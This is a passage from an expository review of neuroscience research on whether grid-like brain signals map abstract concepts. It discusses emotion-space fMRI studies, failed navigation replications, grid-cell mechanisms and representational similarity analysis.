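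The signal had the sixfold pattern in many of the regions that show it during navigation, and it was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. This was an important result, but a space of neck and leg lengths is closer to perception than to most human concepts. The vowel study also reports activity without the sixfold pattern, so not every such space seems to produce it.

Simone Viganò and Manuela Piazza came closer to concepts by teaching people four made-up words for objects that varied in size and in the pitch of a sound. After nine days of training, the entorhinal cortex seemed to show the signal for movements between the four categories. But Bokeria, Henson and Mok (2021) offer another explanation in *Map-Like Representations of an Abstract Conceptual Space in the Human Brain*. The categories formed a square, so the experiment sampled directions only every 45 degrees and left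 out movements 60 or 120 degrees apart. Much of the effect could have come from opposite movements, such as from "DUN" to "GAL" and back. These involve the same two words, so a region that represented only the words would respond similarly to both movements.

In a later experiment, people adjusted two features of an unfamiliar object until it matched a target. According to eLife's assessment of *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, the experiment replicated the sixfold pattern in the entorhinal cortex. It also found a threefold pattern in the hippocampus, which the original theory had not predicted.

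### Emotions and a virtual room

The strongest recent evidence about everyday concepts comes from *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026). People tend to arrange emotions in a two-dimensional space, by how pleasant they are and how much arousal they involve. Ma and Kragel showed 18 volunteers faces that changed from one emotion to another, and pairs of phrases that suggested different emotions. Each change was a movement through this space. Afterwards the volunteers said whether the pleasantness or the arousal had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

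In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, patterns of activity for two movements correlated at 0.080 on average when both followed the estimated grid lines, and at 0.073 when one was 30 degrees off. The difference is tiny but fairly consistent across people, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.78, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across participants. Ma and Kragel found no such difference in the entorhinal cortex, where *d* was −0.05, although the scanner's signal was poorer there.

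An orientation estimated from phrases predicted activity for faces, and one estimated from faces predicted activity for phrases. This suggests that the signal reflects emotions and not just the appearance of faces. However, when Ma and Kragel built the space from ratings of categories such as anger and fear, prediction worked from phrases to faces but not from faces to phrases. The group's average ratings also predicted activity better than each person's own ratings did. Ma and Kragel point out that individual ratings are noisy. Noise may fully explain the difference, but it is still unclear how well the signal tracks one person's concepts. Replication in a larger group would help, since the effect is subtle and the sample was only 18 people.

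The largest recent failure to find grid-like signals concerns navigation. Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026), in *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, preregistered their main analyses and tested 110 people. Each lay in a scanner while a program moved them around a virtual room, where they had to remember the positions of seven objects. The effect size was 0.07 in the right entorhinal cortex and −0.04 in the left. These results were 7.3 and 8.6 times more likely, respectively, if there was no signal than under the alternative the researchers considered. The left side also showed a statistically significant sevenfold pattern, but further analysis found the evidence for it weak.

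The volunteers had no control over their movement, which may explain why the study found no signal. Carrying a rodent around disrupts its grid cells, and another study using the same passive task also found no signal. Kransberg and colleagues note that other researchers have replicated the signal several times, mostly in tasks where people steered. But people in the emotion experiment didn't steer either, so a signal of this kind can appear without steering. The navigation result shows that the signal is less dependable than the early successes suggested, but it doesn't refute the emotion result, which came from a different brain region and task.

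### Would grid cells produce this signal?

Even a reliable sixfold signal might not come from grid cells. In an orchard with trees in straight rows, someone who walks parallel to a row passes either many trees or none, depending on where she starts, while someone who walks at an odd angle passes a moderate number wherever she starts. If many people start from different places, the average number of trees they pass is about the same in every direction, and only the variation between people changes. Grid cells in a small block of brain tissue are like walkers with different starting points, so their combined activity might not depend on direction.

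Almog, Navarro Schroeder and Doan reach a similar conclusion in *Can grid cells produce hexadirectional signals?* They find that the standard analysis is insensitive to grid firing itself, and that in freely moving rats the sixfold pattern appears in the variance of firing. A scanner could detect this pattern if changes in blood flow were not proportional to firing. For example, if strong bursts had a disproportionately large effect on blood flow, uneven firing would produce a larger signal than even firing with the same average. Almog and colleagues find that some such transformations can produce the signal, but warn that the method can give false positives.

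Other researchers have proposed mechanisms that would change the average. Some grid cells fire mostly when an animal faces a particular direction. If those directions lined up with the grid, the cells would fire more when the animal moved along the grid lines. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, found that this explanation worked best in their simulations. But Reggio, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hexadirectional modulation of grid cell firing by firing rate adaptation*, found that the preferred directions of 251 such cells in rats did not cluster around the grid lines.

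Reggio and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation. An animal moving along a grid line reaches a cell's firing spots in quicker succession, and a cell that has just fired responds less. Among about 1,400 grid cells, they found slightly less firing during movement along the lines, but only after correcting for the rats' speed and location. The usual brain-imaging test could not distinguish this from more firing along the lines, because it would still show a sixfold pattern, with the estimated orientation 30 degrees away from the true one.

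All these recordings come from moving rats, but the doubt extends to concepts because the experiments on birds and emotions rely on the same inference. The doubt is a serious problem for the proposal that grid cells map conceptual spaces. It matters less for whether concepts have neural correlates, since a signal that reliably followed changes in emotion would be informative no matter which cells produced it.

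### Comparing distances in brains and meanings

Researchers can use representational similarity analysis to look for structure among concepts without assuming a grid. They record the pattern of brain activity for each concept and calculate how different each pair of patterns is, usually as 1 minus their correlation. They then compare these distances with those predicted by a theory of meaning. Suppose the brain distances are 0.2 for apple and pear, 0.7 for apple and hammer, and 0.8 for pear and hammer. If a theory predicts distances of 1, 6 and 7 for the same pairs, both sets rank the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1.

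This method avoids one problem raised by multiple realisation. Two people could use different cells to think about apples and still have matching distances, because the researcher calculates the distances within each brain before comparing them.

Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, used the method to compare three ideas about what makes concepts similar. In their first experiment, people read 300 nouns, from "elephant" to "fate", and rated how often they encountered each thing. That gives 44,850 pairs of concepts. The researchers tested two models of each type:

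- Taxonomic models measure distance by category. An apple is close to an orange because both are fruit.
- Distributional models use the company that words keep in texts. "Cow" and "horse" are close because they appear in similar contexts.
- Experiential models use ratings of what experience of a thing is like. The larger one had 48 dimensions, including colour, shape and pleasantness, and the smaller one had eight for the senses and bodily actions.

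The models overlap a lot. Cows and horses, for example, are close on all three accounts. All six models predicted the brain distances in several regions, but the 48-dimension model generally did best. When Fernandino and colleagues removed the overlap statistically, only experiential information still predicted the brain distances. They replicated this result in a second experiment, separately for objects and events. In the first experiment, they had also tried 18 versions of one taxonomic model and kept the one that best fitted the brain data, so the comparison was fair to the taxonomic account.

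However, their question may have favoured the models based on experience, because people who judge how often they come across apples have a reason to remember seeing and eating them. The brain activity a word evokes varies with the task, so asking whether an apple is a fruit might have given the taxonomic models a better result. Fernandino and colleagues also stress that their models describe what information the activity contains, not how the brain is organised to encode it.

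Mark and colleagues set out to overcome another limit of the method, which is that comparing distances across two tasks requires knowing which item in one corresponds to which item in the other. They taught people networks of pictures by showing the pictures in sequences that followed the links. Two of the networks were triangular lattices that differed in size and used different pictures, so no picture in one had an obvious counterpart in the other. The researchers therefore examined which voxels' activity rose and fell together while people worked with each network, rather than comparing distances between pictures.

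In the entorhinal cortex, these joint patterns carried over from one lattice to the other. Mark and colleagues found no clear evidence that the patterns carried over between two networks made of clusters, but they suggest that shortcomings of the experiment may explain this. Many human concepts seem to form clusters, such as fruit and tools, so the result for lattices may not extend to them.

### Does the brain use the map?

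An experimenter may be able to read information from brain activity that the brain never uses. Similarly, a visitor can often tell from an electricity meter that someone has turned on the oven, but the oven doesn't use the meter's reading to operate. Pohl and colleagues' measure of functionality is meant to distinguish information the brain uses from information that only an experimenter reads.

In the emotion experiment, for example, the sixfold signal was not clearly stronger when people's judgements agreed with the ratings than when they disagreed. But a separate signal for the distance between two emotions predicted agreement. Ma and Kragel conclude that the region contains a map of emotions and separately encodes information more closely related to decisions.

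Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain. The data, from 18 people, favoured no link between the sixfold signal and agreement by only about two to one. Large changes in emotion are also easier to judge than small ones, so the distance signal might reflect how easy or certain a judgement was without contributing to it.

Defenders of the map can also argue that the task hardly needed one, because each question was about either pleasantness or arousal and nobody had to combine the two dimensions. Ma and Kragel suggest using questions that require both. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* cites earlier studies in which grid-like signals correlated with performance, although it calls its own evidence for the signal incomplete. Even a strong correlation would not show that the signal improves performance, because attentive people might have both clearer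 signals and better scores.

In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people had to apply what they had learned to a rotated version of a task. The grid-like code rotated too, but it lagged behind their behaviour. Something else must therefore have guided their first correct responses, though the code might still help later. To show that the brain uses such a map, researchers would have to disturb it and see whether people made the errors that a distorted map would cause.

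### Finding one concept on the map

A brain could have the right structure even if we couldn't tell from it which concept a person is using. The sixfold signal is an extreme case. It is the same for opposite directions, because 180 degrees is a multiple of 60, so a change from sadness to happiness gives the same signal as the reverse. Similarly, the patterns that carried over between the two lattices in Mark and colleagues' study can't identify a picture, because the lattices had different pictures.

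Distances are more informative. Someone with a table of distances between a country's towns, but not their names, could probably identify each town by comparing the table with an atlas. This method fails if the layout is too regular. If apple and pear are as close as hammer and saw, and every fruit is equally far from every tool, swapping the fruit with the tools leaves the table unchanged. Real concepts are presumably less regular, and there are thousands of them, so an accurate table might match them in only one way. But a similarity analysis can succeed just because fruit differs from tools, even if the data are too noisy to tell an apple from a pear.

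Bellmund and colleagues propose that, alongside the grid, place cells could mark particular points on the map. Ma and Kragel similarly suggest that the hippocampus represents specific emotion concepts, while prefrontal and entorhinal regions represent how those concepts are related. As this division predicts, they found no sixfold signal in the hippocampus, but this is weak support because many other accounts predict the same result. Concept cells are better evidence that the hippocampus can represent particular things, though nobody has yet shown that they mark positions on such a map.

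On a map, the direct route between two points also can't be longer than a detour through a third, but people's judgements of similarity sometimes break this rule. The moon is like a lamp because both shine, and like a ball because both are round, yet a lamp is not much like a ball. Bokeria and colleagues point out that Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati found violations even with simple two-dimensional stimuli like those used in imaging experiments. One explanation, which fits Mok and Love's account well, is that people give more weight to light when comparing the moon with a lamp, and to shape when comparing it with a ball. If so, a single fixed table of distances will not capture how people use their concepts.
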